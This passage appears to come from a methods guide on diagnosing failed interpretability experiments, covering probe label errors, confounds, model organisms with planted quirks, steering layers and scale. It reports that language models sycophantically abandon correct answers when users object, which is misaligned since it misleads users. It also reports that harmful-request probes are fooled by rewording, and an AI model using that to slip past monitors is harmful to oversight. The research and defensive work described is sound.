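In the imaginary sentiment experiment, the word-counting classifier scored 0.80 on the same reviews as the probe. If random errors had flipped more than 20% of the labels, even a perfect classifier would have scored below 0.80. With 20% flipped, the probe's 0.58 would correspond to at most 0.63 on correct labels, so random errors in the test labels can't explain the failure. Systematic errors could explain it if, for example, a program had labelled the reviews by counting words, because the word-counting classifier would then make the same mistakes as the labels.

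Wrong training labels need a separate test because they affect what the probe learns. The researcher can train one probe on examples with corrected labels and another on the same examples with their original labels. If only the first probe works, the wrong labels caused the failure.

Even standard datasets contain many doubtful labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that read the latents of a sparse autoencoder, using datasets that included CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labeled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's label for 25% of 1,000 randomly chosen sentences. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check,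 so some of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes.

The latent agreed with the vote on the disputed sentences more often than an ordinary probe did. But these are by definition the sentences where CoLA's labels contradict the vote, so a probe that had learned those labels well would do badly on them. Across all the sentences, the latent and the probe had about the same accuracy against the vote, so the latent did worse on the undisputed ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where the ordinary probe contradicted the labels, so a researcher doesn't need a sparse autoencoder to find label errors this way.

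### Match the examples to expose a confound

Another dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes used only the last token. In a dataset of requests, a final question mark could separate the classes in the same way.

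Kantamneni and colleagues also found this confound with an ordinary probe, which scored punctuation highest when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text. General text is better for this check than the original dataset, where the top-scoring examples will tend to have both the property and the confound. In a blog post about the work, lead authors Subhash and Josh warn that the check may miss a confound that is only the second or third strongest influence on the probe.

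A researcher who suspects a confound can then build examples that have the confound without the property, or the property without the confound. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. That made a confound plausible but didn't establish one, since harmful and harmless requests really do differ in wording.

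They then had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new requests as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8–37% of them. When the language model reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

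The rewording test covered only harmless requests, so a probe that classified every reworded text as harmless would have passed it. A complete test needs both harmful and harmless requests, each in the original and in new wording. The probe detects content if its scores follow the content in both wordings, but it has learned the confound if they follow the wording.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time, so they were probably not too small to recognise harm. However, asking the question changes the activations, so the information may not have been available in the activations the probes used.

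A confound can also make a sound probe look bad by helping its baseline. If the favourable reviews in the sentiment experiment are longer, the word-counting classifier can use their length, which the activation at the last token may not encode. Matching the reviews by length would then lower the baseline's score of 0.80 and leave the probe's score of 0.58 unchanged.

### Keep the structure and remove the meaning

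Sometimes the overall structure of a dataset, rather than any single feature, produces the result. *LLMs Explain't* describes this problem in property inference, a method that takes the vectors BERT assigns to words before its first layer and predicts properties that people have listed for those words, such as "bird" for "raven". Researchers often treat accurate predictions as evidence that the vectors contain the properties.

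*Prediction is not Explanation*, an earlier paper by the same group (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), describes the controls in more detail. One dataset, McRae, lists 2,526 properties for 541 nouns. Its score, F1, combines the share of the top ten predictions that are right with the share of the word's properties they cover. The other, Binder, rates 534 words on 62 scales, and its score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

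| What the method had to predict | McRae (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| The real properties | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| The real properties, given the properties themselves as input | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Random properties, with the same number per word | 0.10 | |
| The real properties, but with random categories | 0.23 | |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

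The McRae dataset keeps the score low whatever the vectors contain, so a score of 0.25 doesn't show that BERT's vectors contain little about the properties being tested. Even with the answers as input, the method reached only 0.27. About 67% of the properties belong to a single word, so when that word is in the test set, the training set has no example of the property.

The method's apparent success on Binder may be misleading. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the scale's name, the method predicted these meaningless numbers almost as well as the real ratings. They suspect that the many tied ranks are responsible. Another possible reason is that the scale names have the same lengths for every word, so one average ranking would fit most words fairly well. Predicting that average ranking for every word would be a simple check.

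Some of the evidence is weaker than *LLMs Explain't* suggests. It describes the scores for shuffled and real properties as nearly the same, but on McRae they were 0.10 for shuffled properties and 0.25 for real ones. It also emphasizes that the score fell only to 0.23 when categories were randomized, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building. But words in McRae have about 13 properties on average, so replacing a few of them may not change the overall score much. Scoring the categories separately would have been a better test.

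A different metric did distinguish the real ratings from the nonsense data. Herasimchyk and colleagues counted how many of each Binder word's ten nearest neighbours the predictions preserved. The share preserved was 0.56 for the real ratings, 0.30 for the word lengths and 0.19 for random numbers. They conclude that the method recovers which words are similar, but not which properties make them similar.

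In one control, the researcher replaces the dataset's meaningful values with meaningless ones, keeps the layout the same, and repeats the whole analysis. If the score hardly changes, the layout could have produced it. In a second control, the researcher predicts the real values from themselves to find how high a score the dataset allows.

### Swap the dataset to find a mismatch

When a probe trained on dataset A fails on dataset B, the researcher can train a new probe on part of B, using as many examples as the first probe had, and test it on the rest. If the new probe succeeds, B contains the information and the first probe failed because the datasets differ. If the new probe fails too, B may be harder or badly labelled, or the cause may lie outside the data. The researcher can also test the new probe on A. If it works there, A probably contains a confound that B lacks, since the probe trained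 on A failed on B.

Wang and colleagues found that probes could perform much worse on new datasets. They trained the probes on harmless instructions and one of two collections of harmful requests. The probes caught only 0.4–43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another collection, but correctly classified 79–95% of a new set of harmless requests.

These figures could mean that the probes had lost all the relevant information, or only that the scores of all the new texts had shifted towards "harmless". AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so calculating it on the new harmful and harmless requests together would distinguish the two explanations. If the AUROC were high, the researcher could repair the probe without retraining it, by using a few of the new texts to choose a new threshold.

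When a tool has several trained parts, the training data for any of them can differ from the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a sparse-autoencoder probe to recognise the phrase "living room" in English text, then tested it on French translations. The AUROC of the probe's main latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

The probe may have done worse in French because it relied on irrelevant latents or because the relevant latents didn't work in French. Removing the latents that a language model judged least relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had dropped. The main latent didn't respond at all to the French phrase for "living room". Retraining only the probe can't change how a latent responds, so testing the autoencoder for a mismatch means retraining the autoencoder itself on target text, as one team did with chat data when looking for harmful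 intent.

### Test the excuse that the data were unsuitable

Blaming the data for a method's failure becomes a testable claim when someone names the conditions in which the method should do better.

Sparse autoencoders lose some information when they reconstruct activations, so ordinary probes should do better when good data are plentiful. But when data are scarce or noisy, a probe limited to a few meaningful latents might be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Subhash and Josh write that they chose difficult conditions to "force out" this advantage.

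Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, whose tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the main experiments on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Condition | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples |
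| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text or altered names |

For scarce and imbalanced data, they imitated a practitioner choosing a tool. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they added the sparse-autoencoder probes to the choice and did the same again. The benefit of having them available under condition $r$ is

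$$\Delta(r) = \text{AUROC}_{\text{with SAE probes}}(r) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{without}}(r)$$

If unsuitable data were masking an advantage, $\Delta$ should rise above zero as conditions get harder. On average, it did not rise meaningfully above zero at any setting. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure selected a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

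When labels are wrong or the data has shifted, the validation examples are unreliable too, so validation performance is not a sound basis for choosing a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. They again found no advantage, and on the shifted data the sparse-autoencoder probe often did worse.

These results are strong evidence against the four excuses tested, though sparse autoencoders might still do better under some other condition. They could also help on a few datasets without this showing in the averages. Probes on the last token's latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets, but with this many datasets, some of those wins could be luck.

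An earlier experiment at Anthropic, which used only one dataset and combined latents from all the tokens in a text, found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined latents this way on 60 datasets, sparse autoencoders' share of wins rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave the baselines a good way to combine tokens too. Subhash and Josh say promising results kept disappearing when they improved the baselines, even though they wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

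### Try a test model built another way

Many experiments test a method on a model organism, which is a model with a planted behaviour. The organism is then part of the test data, and it may be unusually easy or hard to interpret.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) studied this with 61 models based on two small language models, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: it gave false information about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in military discussions.

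Each quirk was instilled in seven ways. Six of them trained a finished model further on one of three kinds of data: example answers, invented documents that contained the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers. Each kind was used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, added the quirk to a small part of the data in the model's ordinary preference training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviours arise naturally.

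A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The Italian-food models, for instance, showed their quirk in 9–15% of their answers to relevant questions. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared elsewhere, and excluded models whose quirk was too easy to guess from ordinary answers.

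The researchers then applied four interpretability methods: activation oracles, steering, and two "lenses" that translate activations into words. In the first version of the study, which used 54 models, they excluded scores that could be noise. Among the remaining scores, the easiest model to interpret scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the hardest, depending on the quirk and the method. The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks, although integrated training often produced models that were hard to interpret.

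Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were consistently harder to interpret than those trained on adapted real ones, although the quirk was about equally strong in both. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake models, whose scores were generally too low to vary much.

The current version also includes 96 models trained on answers from other models that already had a quirk, through training or an instruction. OLMo models learned from Gemma models and vice versa. Activation oracles were 41.1% accurate on the originally trained models and 16.3% accurate on these copies, even though most of the copies showed the quirk about as often.

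A failure on one model organism is therefore weak evidence against a method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound method finds the behaviour in 40% of organisms and a useless one appears to find it in 5%. One failure then gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.60, or 1.6, in favour of the method being useless. Three independent failures raise it to about 4. One success gives a ratio of 8 in favour of the method being sound, but it shows only that the method can work on that kind of organism. If integrated training resembles natural development more closely, success on the usual organisms may exaggerate how well the method would work on behaviour that wasn't deliberately trained in.

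After a failure, the researcher should test the method on other model organisms that have the same behaviour at about the same strength, but were built with other training methods and from another base model. If the method works on some of them, the problem was probably in the original organism. If it fails on all of them, the method is more likely to be the cause, though the organisms may still share a flaw. The organisms in this study all had about a billion parameters and simple quirks, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to behaviours such as deception.

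## Test the localization

A sound method can fail because the researcher applied it at the wrong layer, token position or component. This is hard to test because "where is sentiment in this model?" combines three questions: where a probe can read sentiment, where the model uses it to produce an answer, and where changing it changes the answer. Researchers often answer the first question and assume the other two have the same answer, for example when they steer at the layer where a probe scored best.

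| Question | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a probe read the property? | A probe at every layer and position | The same search with shuffled labels |
| Where does the model use it? | Patching the activation, or erasing the property from it | Erasing a random subspace of the same size |
| Where does changing it work? | Steering or editing at each place | Random directions and random places |

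### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit can change it

Early work on facts showed how far these answers can diverge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle". In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies back the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The more of the lost probability this restores, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

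ROME changes a fact by rewriting weights in one layer, which its developers chose using causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tested that choice on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The layer number alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative.

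ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict within a layer. They also tried three other editing methods and four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to predict, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. On this view, causal tracing correctly shows where the model carries a fact, but an edit may work better elsewhere.

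*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. An earlier team had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. In a replication, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

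*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* then tests each set of heads with the best edit training could find, instead of adding a simple direction. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of training with no restriction on the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads also did that well, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

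This result shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of location unless edits made with the same effort fail at random locations. It also means that when a simple edit fails, the problem may be the edit rather than the location. It doesn't show that truthfulness is everywhere, because a trained edit may create a new route to truthful answers instead of using one the model already had.

### The best layer for reading is often a poor one for steering

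*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing for emotions with steering towards them at every layer of three models that accept text, audio and images. The last column shows how much steering four layers at once raised the probability of joy, as judged by a separate classifier.

| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect of steering four layers |
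|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0–27 | 27 | 20 | +0.55 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0–31 | 25 | 15 | +0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o | 0–35 | 10 | 19 | +0.02 |

Steering Qwen at layer 27 alone had an effect of 0.02, the same as steering with a random direction. Wang, Dang and colleagues describe the difference between this and 0.55 as 26-fold, but the 0.55 came from steering four layers. Steering layer 18 alone had an effect of 0.15, about seven times that of layer 27, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer can act on the change. Probes trained on audio or images classified text best at layer 27, but an ordinary text probe might work best at a different layer.

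Probe accuracy is sometimes a good guide to which layers to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that for speaker age in the speech model HuBERT, probe accuracy and steering benefit had a correlation of 0.64 across layers, and the best layers for probing and steering were next to each other. For speaker sex in Whisper, another speech model, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

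The logit lens may predict the best layer for steering better than probe accuracy does. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to see which word the model would produce. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that were over 93% accurate at every layer of the small model Gemma-2-2B, yet steering its early layers had no effect. For four of five types of question, the layer where the logit lens most often gave the right word was the best for steering or almost as good. For the fifth, geography, that layer was 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

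The logit lens needs no training and only one pass through the model per prompt, so it is worth trying before a full steering sweep. It suits questions with one-word answers better than properties such as sentiment, which a model can express in many ways.

Sometimes the layer is right and the direction is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions at the same layer:

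$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is that of $\Delta\mu$. A smaller $\lambda$ corrects for variation within each class, which usually separates the classes better.

They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probing direction. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A researcher who has steered with probe weights and failed should therefore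 try the difference of averages before concluding that the layer is wrong.

### Search widely and confirm the result

The search extends the earlier layer sweep to every token position. It uses the same kind of threshold for the best of many scores, and separate data to confirm the result. A search over attention heads, such as the one in the capitulation study, needs the same precautions.

A separate test set doesn't protect against every mistake. Sadeghi and Becker used one set of reviews to choose the best steering direction for sentiment. On a second set, that direction had 27–56% more effect than the difference of averages. They had computed the directions from whole reviews but steered on different prompts. When they used matching texts for both, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models.

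Several layers may tie for the best score. In *Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, probes on a four-layer network read the depth of nested brackets perfectly at both layer 2 and layer 3, so the random seed determined which layer counted as best. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by 12–14% at one layer and had no effect at the other, so the average over seeds looked like random variation. Jiang's rule is to use the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

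The probe and the intervention must also act on the same activation. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each block returns its own output and the running stream separately, so a researcher who saves only the stream gets the activation from one block earlier. Jiang found that this earlier activation differs from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. A simple check is to write the saved activation back into the model unchanged and confirm that the output stays the same.

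The next step is to patch the places where the probe succeeded. For the earlier pair "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers a positive continuation. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{terrible}}}{m_{\text{great}} - m_{\text{terrible}}}$$

If $R$ is near 1 but steering at the same location does nothing, the location is probably adequate and the problem is the steering direction or strength. If $R$ is near 0, the model may use a different location, or it may have copied the information to several positions, so the researcher should patch several positions at once.

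A high $R$ close to the output is less informative because almost everything that determines the answer passes through the last token in those layers. Jiang restored 97.5% of the difference by patching Mamba's second-to-last layer, on a task where deleting a single direction had almost no effect.

Patching also gives a reasonable strength for steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales the steering vector to the length of the difference between the two runs' activations. If the patch works but the rescaled vector doesn't, steering strength is unlikely to be the problem.

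### Measure whether the change survives

An intervention can succeed at the layer where the researcher applies it and fade before it reaches the output. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stories in Space*, which studies how Llama-3.1-8B follows the emotions in a story. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 on an emotion such as happiness. Linear probes at layer 9 of 32 predicted these ratings well from activations computed before the model saw the question. But adding a probe's direction at a single layer didn't change the ratings.

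To find out why, they steered one layer towards happiness and measured the effect with probes at later layers. The effect disappeared within a few layers. They then steered layers 7 to 14 together, and the effect lasted to the output.

This diagnosis is worth imitating because it both located the fault and removed it. Just trying more layers would have fixed the experiment without explaining why it had failed. Seeing the effect fade would not have been enough either, because it would not have shown whether the fading kept the ratings from changing.

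The result fits the AND gate in the earlier fault tree, where later layers undo the change and the researcher steers only one layer. But the gate needs a third input, the use of probe weights as the direction, because steering a single layer with the difference of averages worked. Changing either the number of layers or the direction was enough to fix the failure.

Steering eight layers also adds a larger total push than steering one. To separate the effect of strength from that of persistence, a researcher can steer one layer with the combined strength of all eight and, separately, steer the same eight layers with random directions. Only the probes after the last steered layer matter, because adding a probe's own direction raises its score whether or not the model responds.

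Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers correct for the intervention. It is also possible that later layers represent happiness in a different direction, which their probes read and the original push doesn't affect. One calculation can separate the two. In a model whose layers add to the residual stream, the difference between the steered and unsteered runs at layer $\ell$ is the original push plus any change in what the later layers write. The share of the push that remains along its own direction is

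$$\rho_\ell = \frac{v \cdot (\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell)}{\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $\tilde h_\ell$ is the steered activation and $h_\ell$ the unsteered one. The value is 1 immediately after steering. If it falls towards 0, later layers are writing the opposite of the push, and steering several layers may overcome them. If it stays near 1 while later probes detect nothing, the push is still there but in a direction those probes don't read. The researcher should then use a direction computed at a later layer.

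### Check that an ablation removed the information

Deleting a probe's direction doesn't show whether the model needs the information if the activation contains that information twice. In Jiang's simplest example, the activation is $h = (y, y)$ and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. A model that uses the second number is unaffected even if it needs $y$, while a model that uses the first may fail even though $y$ is still in the activation.

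Since a new probe can recover its accuracy after one deletion, *Refit the Probe* recommends repeating the deletion. The researcher fits a probe with direction $\hat w$, replaces each activation with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

and continues with a new probe until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all these directions while the model runs, and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

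In small networks with known tasks, deleting the whole set of directions instead of just one reversed the conclusion. One task was parity, which means tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and another was tracking how three objects have been rearranged. On these two tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the above-chance accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78–98% of it in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%.

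Comparing against random directions matters most when the set of deleted directions is large. For nested brackets, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in activations of only 128 numbers, and deleting 100 random directions removed 31–64% of the accuracy. The transformer gave a clearer result at 32 directions, where deleting the probes' directions removed 83% of its accuracy and deleting random ones removed 4%.

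The test is harder to complete in larger models. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, deleting up to 256 directions reduced probes to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. In the other 12, the remaining information may have kept the measured damage too low. The method also removes only information that linear probes can read. In one parity run, no linear probe could recover the answer after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, or a copy at another layer or position.

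On the bracket task, deleting one direction in either pretrained model did the most damage four layers before the layer with the best probe. Because deleting one direction doesn't remove the information, this shows where the network is easiest to disrupt, which may not be where it uses the information.

### What a search of two layers excludes

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct false answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and computed a steering direction from the difference between the average activations for each. They added or subtracted this direction at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe did best, at strengths of 1 to 3 standard deviations. No setting corrected any wrong answers in any model, and neither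 did steering the final layer.

The result suggests that this intervention has little or no useful effect. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, got about 180 of 500 questions wrong, and the intervention corrected none of them, so the true correction rate for this model is probably below 2%. The other models made more errors, so the upper limits on their correction rates are lower.

But the search covered only two layers per model, one of them chosen by probing. The layer chosen by probing was about a tenth of the way through the smallest model and 85% of the way through Qwen. In another model, it was the initial word representations, before any processing. Billa had found early layers ineffective for steering in a different model, and a change at the final layer has no later layers to act on it. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't steer several layers or several tokens at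 once. They conclude that they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or the intervention was badly chosen.

Roy and colleagues may also have measured the wrong outcome for this direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", using a direction that separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Steering seldom produced the right answer, even when the model had given that answer in at least one of five other attempts. If Roy and colleagues' direction works similarly, it might make a model more cautious without helping it recall facts, and a score that counts only corrections wouldn't show that effect.

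Steering may have been unable to correct many of the errors. The smallest models answered only about a tenth of the questions correctly, and steering can't retrieve a fact that a model never learned. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, at most 14% of wrong answers were to questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt. A more informative test would steer only on such questions and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

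A result of exactly zero also needs a positive control. Random pushes corrected 6–9% of the answerable errors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, probably because some right and wrong answers were nearly tied, so one might expect a few lucky corrections over 42 combinations of model and strength. Roy and colleagues mention that one way of loading large models makes the code that accesses activations fail silently, and they took care to avoid it. The easiest next test is to count how many answers changed in any way. If hardly any did, the code and the strength are the first things to check. If many did, the researcher can patch in activations from a prompt that supplies the missing fact, find the layers where this corrects the answer, and steer there.

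## Test the model's scale

An experiment can fail because the model is too small to have the behaviour, or to represent it in a form the method can read. If so, the same protocol should start to work at some larger size. An experiment can also fail because the model is too large for a method that worked on small ones, in which case results should get worse as models of the same family grow. Testing either explanation takes substantial resources, so researchers usually check the data and the localization first.

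### Compare several sizes on equal terms

A sound test uses the same protocol on models of several sizes from at least two model families. At each size, it includes a positive control and a check that the model shows the behaviour. Statistical power should also be similar at every size, which is the hardest part to arrange.

Two sizes are too few. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes for six safety-related properties on 20 models, with up to a million labels per model. Probe error, which is 1 − AUROC, fell with model size roughly as

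$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For telling true statements from false ones in the Qwen2.5 family, $\alpha$ was 0.22, so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%. But fits to just two neighbouring sizes gave values from −0.08 to 0.57, and a negative value means that probes get worse as models grow. With four sizes covering at least a ninefold range, the estimates were all between 0.17 and 0.25.

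Giving every model the same number of labels doesn't give equal power, because small models need more of them. Wu and Wei found that the error with $D$ labels is approximately

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is a constant for each family and task, about 3,400 for true statements in Qwen2.5. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.56 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.68 for the one with 7 billion. With a million labels it gives 0.83 and 0.90. At 1,000 labels the smaller model would seem to represent truth barely at all, when the main problem is a shortage of labels. The formula is only approximate, with a typical error of 0.03. A researcher can check for this problem directly by training each probe on increasing numbers of labels and seeing whether its score is still rising at the end.

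Larger models also have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score well by chance. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Character Information in Language Models*, a study of 16 models from seven families. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, used separate data to choose the best layer and to score it, and checked that the trends also held within families.

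Their results also show that a poor choice of token position can look like an effect of scale. When a prompt asked for a word's last letter, probes at the answer position predicted it better in larger models. At the word's own tokens, accuracy didn't grow reliably with size. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe beat its baseline by 0.31 at the word and 0.26 at the answer position. In phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it did so by 0.34 and 0.43. Someone who probed only the answer position would conclude that small models encode much less information about spelling than they do.

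### The capitulation study

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied what happens when a model answers a trivia question correctly and the user objects. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% of cases, and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. They looked for a direction in the activations at the last token before the model's second reply that would predict a switch. They used the difference between the average activations for switched and kept answers, comparing only replies to the same question so that the direction wouldn't simply separate easy questions from hard ones.

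In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction scored an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find it and 0.53 on new questions. With the full sample, the scores on new questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. As a positive control, the same code distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one, scoring 1.000 in both models. That made a general bug unlikely, but the control was too easy to show that the method could find a weak direction. The paper left open whether larger models would have a usable direction.

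Their follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested eight models on 568 questions. It used four kinds of objection (simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and an appeal to other people's opinions), each worded five ways. Before collecting data, the researchers published their hypotheses and a pass mark, which they call a gate. A direction passed if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average of 20 runs with shuffled labels.

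| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Correct answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 44.2% |
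| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 31.9% |

No model up to 3 billion parameters passed, and all three larger ones did. The positive control scored 1.000 every time.

The small models clearly showed the behaviour, and they always chose the most probable next token, so their activations must have carried some information about the coming reversal. But they may have lacked a single direction, at that one token, strong enough to detect with a sample of this size.

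The researchers then removed the direction from every layer of three models and repeated the conversations on held-out questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversals fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama-3.1-8B, whose direction had barely passed, reversals rose by 1.4 points (interval from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 4.8). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction had failed, reversals fell by 2.1 points (interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1).

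The paper concludes that a direction's AUROC predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are weak evidence for that, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a 4.8-point drop, so its direction could matter just as much. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a closer control than removing a failed direction from a different model. The researchers also planned an ablation in Qwen2.5-14B but postponed it because of its cost.

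### The head scan and the five hazards

The small models might have held the signal in individual attention heads, which would mean the localization was at fault. To check, the researchers scored every head in every model, up to 1,920 of them, and used 200 shuffled runs to set a threshold for the best score. Of the five models that had failed, only Qwen2.5-3B exceeded its threshold, by 0.006. Its three successful heads were in widely separated layers, which suggests they passed by chance. The three larger models all had heads above the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head scored 0.840 against a threshold of 0.821.

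Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B passed the official gate for heads and the three larger models failed it. The gate's second threshold turned out to be faulty, one of five measurement hazards the paper describes. In a comparison of model sizes, a fault that affects some models more than others can look like an effect of scale.

| Hazard | What happened | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed 10–12% of the outcome labels | Ran everything in 32-bit |
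| Merged outcomes | Counting withdrawn answers as reversals changed which objection seemed more effective on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Counted the two separately |
| Wording | Some objections didn't ask the model to reconsider, and it disputed the objection instead, for example by replying that it has no friends. Such replies made up 50–99% of apparent withdrawals | Graded the withdrawals a second time |
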